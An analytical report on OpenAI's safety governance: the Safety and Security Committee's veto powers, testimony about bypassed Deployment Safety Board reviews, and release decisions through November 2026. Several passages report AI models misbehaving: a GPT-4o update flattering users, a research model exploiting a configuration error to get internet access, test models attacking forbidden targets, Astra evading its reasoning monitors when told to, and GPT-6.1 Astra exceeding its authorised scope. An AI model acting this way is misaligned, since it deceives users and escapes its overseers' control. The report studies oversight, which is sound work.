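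Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) describes the nonprofit as having "approval rights" over safety and security decisions. The group, which had campaigned against the original plan, quotes weaker language from the agreements, which mentions only a power to halt. It acknowledges that the agreements don't fully define the committee's powers. Those powers must be consistent with practice before the reorganisation, but the earlier practice is apparently set out in a September 2024 document that OpenAI has not made public.

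The unpublished document could require the SSC's approval, set a deadline for sending the committee test results, or limit when it may intervene. Any of these provisions would matter more than most of what OpenAI has published. Until the document is released, it is unclear from the public texts whether a launch needs the SSC's approval or the committee can only intervene to stop one.

OpenAI's most recent wording, in *Managing frontier AI risk* from November 2026, leaves unclear whether the SSC's oversight is certain to happen. The "may be" that makes the SAG's review uncertain can also apply to the next words, "overseen by" the SSC, or it can loosely describe a process that always happens for important models. A blog post doesn't cancel a commitment to an attorney general, so the committee keeps its power to halt a release. But OpenAI's current wording is less definite than MediaNama's 2023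 phrase, "a veto power."

The agreements make the committee's power harder to remove. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice of any transaction that narrows the nonprofit's rights over the company, and the attorneys general can hire experts at OpenAI's expense to examine it. Senior executives must also be available to meet staff of the attorneys general at least quarterly. Before October 2025, OpenAI's board could probably have weakened the committee by changing an internal policy. Now the company would risk legal action if the attorneys general noticed the change and chose to pursue it.

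### Whose side the committee's members are on

Keeping the chair off the company's board is meant to ensure that at least one director has no conflict between the nonprofit's mission and the shareholders' financial interests. In November 2025 he was the only such director. According to Not For Private Gain, the two boards otherwise had the same members, so every other director on the committee also helped run the company whose releases the committee could halt.

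The attorneys general dealt with this mainly through legal duties. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. That should help a director who wants to refuse a launch, since he can tell investors that the law left him no choice. It does less to restrain a director who sincerely believes that the mission requires OpenAI to stay ahead of its rivals, because he can approve a risky release and feel that he has done his duty.

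Not For Private Gain also argues that the nonprofit's financial interest in the company could bias the committee towards speed. The nonprofit owns about 26% of the company, a stake worth around $130 billion at the time of the reorganisation, and will receive more shares if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. This incentive is real but indirect, because the money would go to the nonprofit, whereas an executive with shares gains personally from a successful launch.

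Shareholders can also remove directors from the company's board by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. They can't remove the SSC's chair this way, because the chair isn't on that board. Other members could lose their company seats after an unpopular refusal but keep their places at the nonprofit. The conditions in Delaware's summary don't include fixed terms for committee members or protection against removal by their fellow nonprofit directors, so any threat to their committee seats would come from those directors.

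In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, stressing that these figures were subjective. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and listed slowing development among the measures developers could take.

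His arrival probably matters for two of the six conditions for a forceful veto. He has the technical background to question a Capabilities Report himself, so the committee depends less on what executives tell it. He has also publicly committed himself to the view that the danger is near, which would make it awkward for him to approve a model he thought unsafe. But he is one of several members, and the public documents don't give the committee's voting rules. If a halt needs a majority, he can't bring one about without persuading other members.

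Delaware also required that, within a year of the reorganisation, the nonprofit have at least two directors who are not on the company's board. Christiano's statement mentions only the nonprofit. If he is not also on the company's board, he would be the second such director.

Kolter himself is sceptical of documents. He wrote that his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The published texts show that he isn't on the company's board, but not whether he receives the test results a month before launch or on the same morning, or how many staff the committee has to help it read them. Not For Private Gain argued that the committee would need ample resources to be effective. The conditions it describes guarantee access to the company's research, models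 and employees, but don't set a budget for the committee.

### Who can rewrite the rules

If a safety committee can stop a release but can't control the release rules, others may change those rules. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that it would build an integrated safety framework, with defined criteria for launching models, and that the SSC would approve it. Later documents give the committee less authority over the rules. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the SAG reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and leadership makes the final decision through the ordinary process. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI presents material changes to the SSC "for oversight" and publishes them, with reasons, within 30 days.

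Oversight may amount to approval in practice, because a committee that dislikes a new threshold can threaten to halt every model released under it. But that threat is a drastic response to a change of wording, and members might reasonably save it for a more serious dispute.

The first rewrite of the framework shows how much such changes can matter. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI scored each model after applying safeguards and could deploy only those that scored "medium" or below. Under the 2025 version, it can deploy a model with High capability if the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. OpenAI explained that re-running capability tests with safeguards in place had been a flawed method. There is a good technical argument for this, because a safeguard may consist of monitoring users or restricting access, which a test of the model alone would miss. But a reviewer can no longer point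 to a score that forbids the launch, and must instead convince executives, who may disagree and who make the final decision, that the safeguards are insufficient.

OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It can do so only if it rigorously confirms the rival's release, judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change publicly and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than simply letting OpenAI match its competitors, but they still let a competitor's behaviour lower the standard when executives are most eager to launch. The SSC, which can go beyond the thresholds, would have to be the one to hold to the old standard if anyone did.

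### Anthropic's officer and its trust

Under the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic used in 2025, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer jointly judged whether a model had reached a capability threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. The officer's duties included approving decisions to train or deploy models, so a launch needed his agreement. No published rule requires OpenAI to get the agreement of its SAG or SSC before a launch. However, the officer was an Anthropic employee, so he had less independence than a director of a separate nonprofit.

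If Anthropic's chief executive and the officer decided to proceed, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) beforehand, but they did not need either body's consent. The trust's main power is to elect directors of Anthropic, which it could use to replace directors who tolerated dangerous launches. Doing so would take longer than a launch, though, and would not affect a model already in use.

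Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3 in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause if its safeguards weren't adequate for a model's capabilities. Version 3 dropped that commitment for when Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors. In that case, an officer who thought the safeguards inadequate could no longer tell the chief executive that the company's own policy required a pause, and would have to persuade him that pausing was worth falling behind competitors.

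## Testimony on OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, 2022–2023

Some sworn testimony addresses whether OpenAI followed its own safety policies. Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued the company in 2024, claiming that Sam Altman and others had abandoned its charitable mission. His lawyers asked former executives and directors how the company had treated its own safety reviews. Some of the answers concerned the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which reviewed releases in the GPT-4 period, before OpenAI had a Safety and Security Committee.

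Musk lost in May 2026, when an advisory jury found that he had sued too late and the judge adopted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Because the verdict was about timing, it doesn't settle whether the witnesses were right about the safety reviews.

### What needed the DSB's approval

The DSB was a joint committee of OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and had the right to use its technology in products such as Bing, according to Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*, a Romanian report that draws on Forbes. OpenAI had said that the DSB would "approve decisions to deploy models above a certain capability threshold", as quoted in a letter from Senator Warren's office (2024) to Altman. Read literally, this statement required the DSB's approval for any launch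 above the threshold, which is stronger than anything in OpenAI's later published rules.

The letter asked Altman what the threshold was, how the DSB made decisions, and who could veto a release or overrule a veto. There seem to be no public answers, and the DSB's membership doesn't appear to be public either, so it is hard to say whether the DSB held a reserved veto right at all. If its members were the executives who wanted the launches, its approval was an ordinary management decision. If Microsoft's members could refuse on their own, the DSB had some independence from OpenAI's executives, although Microsoft wanted the products too.

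Even a genuine approval from the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) in 2022 may have been weak evidence that a model was safe. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director from 2021 to 2023, testified that making AI models is closer to alchemy than to chemistry, so there is no clear-cut way to test them for safety. She said the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*).

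### The December 2022 approvals

In the winter of 2022, reportedly in December, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Toner reportedly asked for the records and learned that the DSB had approved only one of the three. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises a book by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who tells this story from insiders' accounts. Because the story is journalism rather than testimony, the insiders' names and motives matter more than usual.

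If the account is right, the directors received false information about a safety review, but that doesn't mean anyone bypassed the review. The DSB may have refused the other two enhancements, still been considering them, or never received them. The published accounts don't show whether OpenAI shipped them without approval, which would have been a bypass. If it waited for approval, the DSB's power worked as intended, regardless of what Altman had told the directors.

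Altman may also have been mistaken about where the DSB's work stood. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman always had a harmless-sounding explanation for each incident, and that this was why the directors took so long to act (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). An outsider can't tell from a single incident whether such an explanation is true, and apparently the directors couldn't either.

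The episode fits the theory that a chief executive who values control will tell a strict board less, except that Altman reportedly told the directors something untrue. Directors can check a false statement against a record, which they can't do when nobody tells them about an event, as happened in the next episode.

### Microsoft's test in India

Also in 2022, Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into Bing in India as a test before the DSB had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on its preparations for highly capable AI, described the test to the jury, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. The rule required the DSB to review the model first, so this is the clearest bypass in the testimony.

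*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that Altman didn't tell the directors about the test. The public found out roughly a year and a half after it took place. According to the letter from Senator Warren's office, which cites a June 2024 New York Times article, Microsoft at first denied the test, then admitted it after a former OpenAI employee came forward and reporters asked questions.

Detection was slow partly because, until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of their vested shares if they criticised the company. In Becker's terms, such an agreement lowers the chance of detection, even if nobody wrote it with safety reviews in mind.

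No account mentions a sanction at the time against Microsoft or anyone at OpenAI. But TechCrunch reported that the test was one of the warning signs that led the directors to dismiss Altman about a year later. In its letter, Warren's office also asked Altman to list every time an OpenAI product had bypassed safety protocols. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published such a list.

Campbell told the jury that the model in India posed no huge risk. She worried about the precedent, because OpenAI needed reliable habits before its technology became more powerful. If she is right about the risk, the DSB would probably have approved the test, so bypassing the board changed the procedure and perhaps the date, but not which model people in India used.

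The low risk makes the bypass less harmful but a little more worrying as a sign of how the rule worked. The model would have passed the review, so complying should have caused Microsoft only some delay. A company that skips such a review either expects almost no penalty or hasn't thought about the review at all, and either is a bad sign for whether it would comply with a review that might end in refusal.

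Microsoft ran the test, which further complicates the case. A veto inside OpenAI binds OpenAI's employees, but a partner that already has the model and a right to use it can go ahead unless a contract or its own managers stop it. Giving Microsoft a part in the DSB should have helped with this, but evidently didn't help enough. It isn't clear whether Altman knew of the test before it began.

### The GPT-4 Turbo review

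Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer, and its safety teams reported to her. In a deposition (sworn questioning before trial) that the court watched in May 2026, she testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. A lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). She answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

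Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who headed the legal department, and then made sure the DSB reviewed the model. The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. The identification is probably right, because OpenAI's own lawyer used the same name when she questioned another witness.

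The accounts conflict on whether the review took place. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended at trial that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofits, to assume this was true. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion relied on Molo's assumption, so it is not evidence that Altman released the model without a review.

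Murati's version deserves more weight than Molo's. She was there, she was responsible for the teams concerned, and her claim that the review happened made the story less damaging to Altman in a lawsuit where her testimony otherwise hurt him. (It also made her look diligent, which is a reason for some caution.)

Ilya Sutskever's evidence for Murati's account came from Murati herself. In 2023 Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman. One heading accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion on the DSB. In October 2025 Sutskever told OpenAI's lawyer that all the screenshots in that section had come from Murati and that he had never spoken to Kwon about the matter (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He also said he didn't know whether the DSB had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo, and that he had come to realise he hadn't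 known whether Altman supported or opposed a review.

So the claim that Altman misstated the legal department's view rests on Murati's testimony and whatever her screenshots show. Kwon could confirm it or suggest an innocent explanation, such as an ambiguous answer that Altman took for an exemption. The lawyer's question to Murati doesn't distinguish an untrue statement from a deliberate lie.

Some retellings also merge the GPT-4 Turbo episode with the India test, which produces a story worse than either, with a false claim of exemption followed by an unreviewed release. In India, Microsoft ran a version of GPT-4 in 2022 without the DSB's review, and nobody is known to have claimed a legal exemption. Altman is said to have claimed one for GPT-4 Turbo, but the review went ahead because Murati didn't take his word for it.

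GPT-4 Turbo is the only one of the three cases in which someone is known to have enforced the review before a release. Murati did so without any special power over releases. She needed a reason to doubt what Altman had told her, a colleague who could confirm or deny it, and enough seniority to insist on the review. A junior engineer who had been told the same thing might well not have pursued it. No account reports what the DSB decided or whether it asked for changes, so the review may not have changed the release.

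### Altman's replies and the witnesses' interests

Altman defended his honesty in general terms, testifying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*). When Molo said that business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied that he had heard people say that (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). Published reports of his testimony contain no specific answer about the approvals, the India test or GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI argued that Musk sued mainly to undermine a competitor of his own AI company, xAI. Its lawyers also got Campbell to concede that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

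OpenAI's argument about Musk's motives is plausible, but the witnesses' motives matter more here, and they vary. Murati now runs a competing AI company. Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, lost their seats after trying to remove Altman and have reason to show they were right. Sutskever also founded a rival company, but he still held a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

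The witnesses were also recalling events from two or three years earlier, in answer to questions that lawyers had written to win a case. An oath makes it risky to invent events, but it does much less to prevent errors in memories that have become fixed through retelling.

Three things make the testimony more credible than this suggests. In May 2024, two years before the trial, Toner had already accused Altman of withholding information and misrepresenting events. Sutskever's memo dates from 2023, so the complaint about GPT-4 Turbo can't have been invented for the lawsuit. Several witnesses also gave testimony that didn't help the side that called them, such as Campbell's remark about the low risk in India and Sutskever's admission that he had relied on secondhand knowledge.

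DSB records showing when the board received each model and what it decided would settle most of the disagreements. While those records remain private, readers can be fairly confident that the India bypass happened, since Microsoft eventually admitted it, and somewhat less confident about Altman's exact words to Murati and to the directors.

### Altman's dismissal and return

OpenAI's directors voted on 16 November 2023 to dismiss Altman, the strongest sanction a board can impose on a chief executive, but he was back five days later.

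The vote was not a penalty for skipping the DSB in particular. Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns, and that the reason was a pattern of behaviour involving honesty and candour rather than any one act. McCauley listed resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior managers. OpenAI had also launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling them or the other directors, and Toner found out from screenshots on Twitter. No known rule required OpenAI to tell the directors, so the launch wasn't a bypass, but they had no chance to object.

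McCauley told the court that the directors had little confidence that the information they received allowed them to make informed decisions. The dismissal is therefore best understood as an attempt to enforce the requirement that the chief executive tell his overseers the truth, because every other safety power depended on it.

The attempt collapsed quickly. At one meeting Murati, whom the directors had made interim chief executive, and other executives gave them 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, or else the executive team would quit. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, publicly offered to hire Altman and any employees who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to do so, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Bloomberg. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal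 and had thought it appropriate. Of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. (He later joined the Safety and Security Committee.)

Enforcement may have failed because the directors never had the power they seemed to have. They could dismiss Altman with a vote, but they couldn't run OpenAI without its employees or against Microsoft, which supplied its computing power. The employees also had money at stake, since the dismissal coincided with an offer that would let them sell shares. Sutskever testified that he wasn't worried about his own shares. Toner and McCauley wrote in the Economist in 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". If so, a chief executive with loyal staff and a rich partner can mostly disregard the threat of dismissal, and a safety committee that relies on that threat has less power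 than its charter suggests.

The other reading is that the directors had real power and used it badly. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. His memo named people who could confirm or correct its claims. He did not speak to any of those he was asked about because it "didn't occur" to him, and he did not recall the directors discussing it. The directors were then reluctant to explain themselves to the people whose support they needed. Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, yet she said she wanted him to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

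Toner may have made matters worse. Sutskever recalled executives warning that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying, in effect, that it would be consistent. Her position was defensible because a nonprofit director's duty was to the mission, not the company, but it was a poor way to persuade executives to stay. That weekend, by Sutskever's account, the directors also discussed merging OpenAI into Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over.

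The two readings partly overlap. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he believed Altman would make the discussions "disappear". Directors who believe this can't openly interview a dozen managers first, so they act on thin evidence and surprise everyone. The directors' weak position probably caused some of the bad process, but not all of it. Once the vote was over, secrecy no longer protected anything obvious, and the directors could have given their reasons that weekend.

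Murati is the best available test of whether a fuller explanation from the directors would have been enough, because she already knew much of what they knew. She still wanted Altman back, saying that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". A fuller explanation might have moved employees who had heard only Altman's side, but Microsoft's agreement in advance, or a successor whom the staff trusted, would probably have done more. The directors needed allies at least as much as arguments, which supports the view that enforcement was structurally weak, though they may also have used it poorly.

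The directors also appear to have imposed no smaller penalty before dismissing Altman. The testimony contains no sign that they cut anyone's pay, ordered an outside audit of the DSB or held up a release after they learned of the India test. Dismissing a chief executive is so disruptive that directors are unlikely to do it over one missed review, and Toner's account of years of accepted excuses is what one would expect from a board with no smaller penalty in regular use. Altman could reasonably have expected a single breach to go unpunished.

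Murati testified that after Altman returned from his brief removal, he still put off controversial decisions and told people what they wanted to hear. The reconstituted board had a law firm investigate the dismissal, but the firm produced no written report, according to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation. The only inquiry with access to everyone involved therefore left no public finding on whether Altman misled the directors about the DSB.

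## OpenAI's release decisions since its safety committee gained power to delay them

In September 2024, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gained authority, along with the full board, to delay a release. Two launches that drew heavy criticism in spring 2025 still went ahead as planned. OpenAI made larger changes to its release plans in 2026, after the US government had asked for a say in one launch and OpenAI's own test models had broken into Hugging Face. Public accounts of these decisions mention executives, researchers and officials, but no action by the committee.

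The table grades the best-documented decisions on the scale from unchanged to withheld. The SSC had no visible role in any of them.

| Date | Release | Outcome | Trigger | Who is said to have decided | Rival causes of any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | Unchanged | Staff fitted the tests to the launch date | OpenAI's management | No change to explain |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | Unchanged, with no safety report | OpenAI didn't class it as a frontier model | OpenAI's management | No change to explain |
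| April 2025 | GPT-4o update | Unchanged, then withdrawn within days | Users complained of flattery | OpenAI's management | Bad publicity |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 | Restricted during a preview | The US government asked for a staggered release | Altman, at the government's request | Anthropic's similar launch in April |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Delayed by some weeks, with cyber functions restricted | Possible Critical cyber capability | OpenAI, citing its framework | The Hugging Face incident; interest from the government |
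| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | Withheld | Researchers' concerns that it exceeded its authority | OpenAI, through its head of safety systems | Recent incidents; political pressure; management's own standards |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Unclear, open to selected customers | Skill at finding software flaws | Not stated | OpenAI may always have meant it for specialists |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Extra safeguards | High risk ratings and weaker resistance to jailbreaks | Not stated | Rules already in force for Critical models |

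These decisions attracted attention, but OpenAI launches many more models. David Robinson, who left the company in 2026, wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. If the SSC asked for two more weeks of testing before one of them and got it, the launch would have looked routine from outside. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee had reviewed the safety evaluations of o1, which it released that month, but didn't say whether the review changed anything.

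### Before the committee could delay a launch

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, which handles text, images and speech, on 13 May 2024, two weeks before it announced the SSC. In July, the Washington Post reported that staff had compressed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date, which OpenAI kept. OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful for its teams but that it hadn't cut corners.

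OpenAI's full board could already overrule management when GPT-4o launched, so that launch does not clearly show what happens without a veto. Comparing launches before and after September 2024 can at best measure the effect of adding a specialised committee.

OpenAI also delayed a release before the reform, when the SSC could only make recommendations. In June 2024, the company postponed GPT-4o's new voice feature by a month, partly to make the model better at detecting and refusing certain content.

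### Two launches in April 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers in April 2025 without a system card, the report on safety tests that usually accompanies a new model. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 wouldn't get a system card because it wasn't a frontier model. OpenAI may still have run the tests, but outsiders couldn't check them.

The classification may also have mattered inside the company. Peters reports in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* that the SSC gets briefings on "major model releases", so a model that management considers minor might never reach the committee. OpenAI hasn't published a rule on who decides what is major.

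Later that month OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that proved sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing even their bad ideas. According to OpenAI's account, published in early May, some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated evaluations looked good, and so did trials in which some users got the new version while others kept the old one. Management relied on these results and launched the update, then began withdrawing it within days.

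The SSC could have taken up this problem. Its chair, Zico Kolter, has since said that its concerns include the effects of AI models on people's mental health. Yet in OpenAI's account, the testers' views conflicted with the measurements, and the committee played no part. The committee may not have heard about the update, since it was a revision of an existing model, or it may have heard and let the update through.

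OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even if it couldn't measure them precisely and users seemed happy. The promise gave testers' doubts more weight but did not give anyone a veto.

OpenAI delayed at least one model for safety reasons in 2025. In July, chief executive Sam Altman postponed a model that anyone could download and run, saying that the company needed more safety tests and couldn't take the model back once it was out. OpenAI released it in August. The delay is equally consistent with the committee asking for more tests and with Altman himself worrying about an irreversible step.

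### The government's request on GPT-5.6

The clearest case of an outside body changing an OpenAI release involves the federal government. In mid-2026 Altman told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the government had asked for a staggered release, according to The Information, which cited two people familiar with the matter. In a memo the next day he wrote that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview. He hoped for a more general release a couple of weeks later.

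An effective veto would leave a record much like this one. A named party asked for a restriction, the chief executive cited the request as his reason, and OpenAI planned the release accordingly. Altman also reportedly told staff that complying was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. A proposer in Cameron's model of veto bargaining reasons the same way when he accepts a smaller launch to avoid a worse outcome. The administration's recent tense dispute with Anthropic had given OpenAI an example of what resistance might involve.

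Altman was explaining an unwelcome restriction to his own employees, some of whom probably knew about the talks with officials, so a false explanation would have been risky. He might still have used the government as an excuse for caution he already favoured. Anthropic had released Mythos, a model with strong cyber abilities, only to selected partners in April, and OpenAI might have copied that approach unprompted.

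The episode also shows that Altman sometimes tells his staff which party asked for a restriction, and that staff sometimes tell reporters. If the SSC had demanded a similar restriction, the public would have had a fair chance of hearing about it.

### GPT-6 Astra, slowed and then restricted

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming Astra model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, the company would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, and it released the model two days later.

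The length of the delay is hard to establish because OpenAI hadn't announced a launch date. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, quotes a spokesperson as saying the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks because everything was paused after Hugging Face". The company then took extra time to make the launch safe. The pause could explain the first part of the delay without a veto, since some of Astra's own training had stopped. The extra time reflects a judgment about release, but the spokesperson didn't say how long it lasted or who asked for it.

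Astra reached customers in stages, starting with organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access. Paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers that included the US government and organisations protecting critical infrastructure. The limit probably cost it some sales, because Forlini reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. But selling dangerous functions only to vetted customers may simply be good business.

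OpenAI also strengthened Astra's safeguards. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that the model refused 91.5% of requests when testers tried to trick it into giving prohibited help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In decoy tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read for signs of misbehaviour. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses this but says that Astra broke security restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI also added monitoring of all outside use in which Astra operates tools, which requires significant computing power.

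A strict committee could have halted the launch over the monitoring problem without citing any threshold. Three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October asked the board and the safety committees to suspend work on models that are harder to oversee, according to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*. The SSC may have demanded the extra monitoring as a condition of its consent, or it may equally have accepted a plan that engineers had already made. Neither of OpenAI's two documents on the launch mentions the SSC.

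OpenAI's handling of Astra is better evidence that the written framework influences its decisions than that the committee does. OpenAI cited the framework when it slowed down in August, when outsiders couldn't have known how capable the model was. But managers were applying the framework to themselves, and they may have done more than it required. OpenAI published the required safeguards on the day it classified Astra as Critical, so the duty to halt development might have lasted only hours. If so, management chose the slowdown as a precaution.

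Managers may also have considered how the government would react. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra. The administration was then designing a process for evaluating models before release, and after GPT-5.6, OpenAI could expect officials to take an interest. Anticipated objections plausibly influenced the decision, but they could have been the government's rather than the SSC's.

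### The training pauses of August and September

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models twice that summer and autumn. Coverage sometimes confused these pauses with the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, as the presenter did in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). A training pause can delay later models, but it doesn't determine whether a finished model goes on sale.

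OpenAI announced the first pause in August. For two weeks, it suspended reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on its latest models intended for deployment. It did not restart its largest planned run until 28 August. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company used the time to harden its research systems and expand monitoring. The new monitoring increased the computing needed for the work it covered by an estimated 20%. Staff now have to pause suspicious activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

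The second pause followed an incident in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI strengthened its systems, had teams of AI agents try to break out of them, and fixed the flaws the agents found. Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI disclosed this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. Outsiders can therefore misdate the company's decisions by weeks.

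The pauses are useful evidence about management because the SSC may have no power to stop a training run. OpenAI stopped training anyway, at substantial cost. Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told a security conference in early August that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". So executives were willing to hold back in 2026 even when a committee refusal was unlikely. The pauses don't show whether they would do the same in a year without an embarrassing breach.

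### GPT-6.1 Astra, withheld

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of concerns its researchers raised, according to Beaumont. Jain, the head of safety systems, told CBS News that there is a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and stopping it from being lazy when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models but did not stay within its scope well enough.

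OpenAI had faced a similar choice with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Both times, people inside the company had doubts about a model's behaviour, but the model did well on something customers value. OpenAI released the update in 2025 but held back in 2026. The SSC could have delayed the release both times, so that power alone can't explain the difference. By 2026 OpenAI had promised to let such doubts block a launch, and the attorneys general had made the committee's power more secure. The models could also do much more damage, as the Hugging Face breach had shown.

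Paul Christiano also joined the committee in September, apparently after GPT-6 Astra's launch and before the decision on its update. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI nomina Paul Christiano nel comitato sicurezza modelli* described the committee as the last filter before release. A sceptical new member could have made the committee stricter, but the internet-access incident happened in the same few weeks and could also explain the refusal. One launch before his appointment and one refusal after it are not enough to separate the two causes.

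OpenAI also gave up fairly little by withholding this model. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still on sale, so customers missed only an improvement to a product they could still buy. Refusing to release GPT-6 Astra itself would have been a much harder test of the company's resolve.

Helen Toner, the former director, told WBOI that holding back was a good decision and said OpenAI had become less sure it could test its models in a controlled way. She doubted that any developer with a competitor "breathing down their neck" would weigh risks as the public would like. OpenAI later said it had held back because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. It added that its new requirements, including stronger evidence of good behaviour during training, slow releases.

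Public pressure may have contributed, but events in November suggest it wasn't enough on its own. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The next day, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol to several groups of ChatGPT subscribers and to software developers (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as the company's new frontier model for customers' hardest projects.

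OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol Critical for cybersecurity. Astra was the company's first public model rated High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests.

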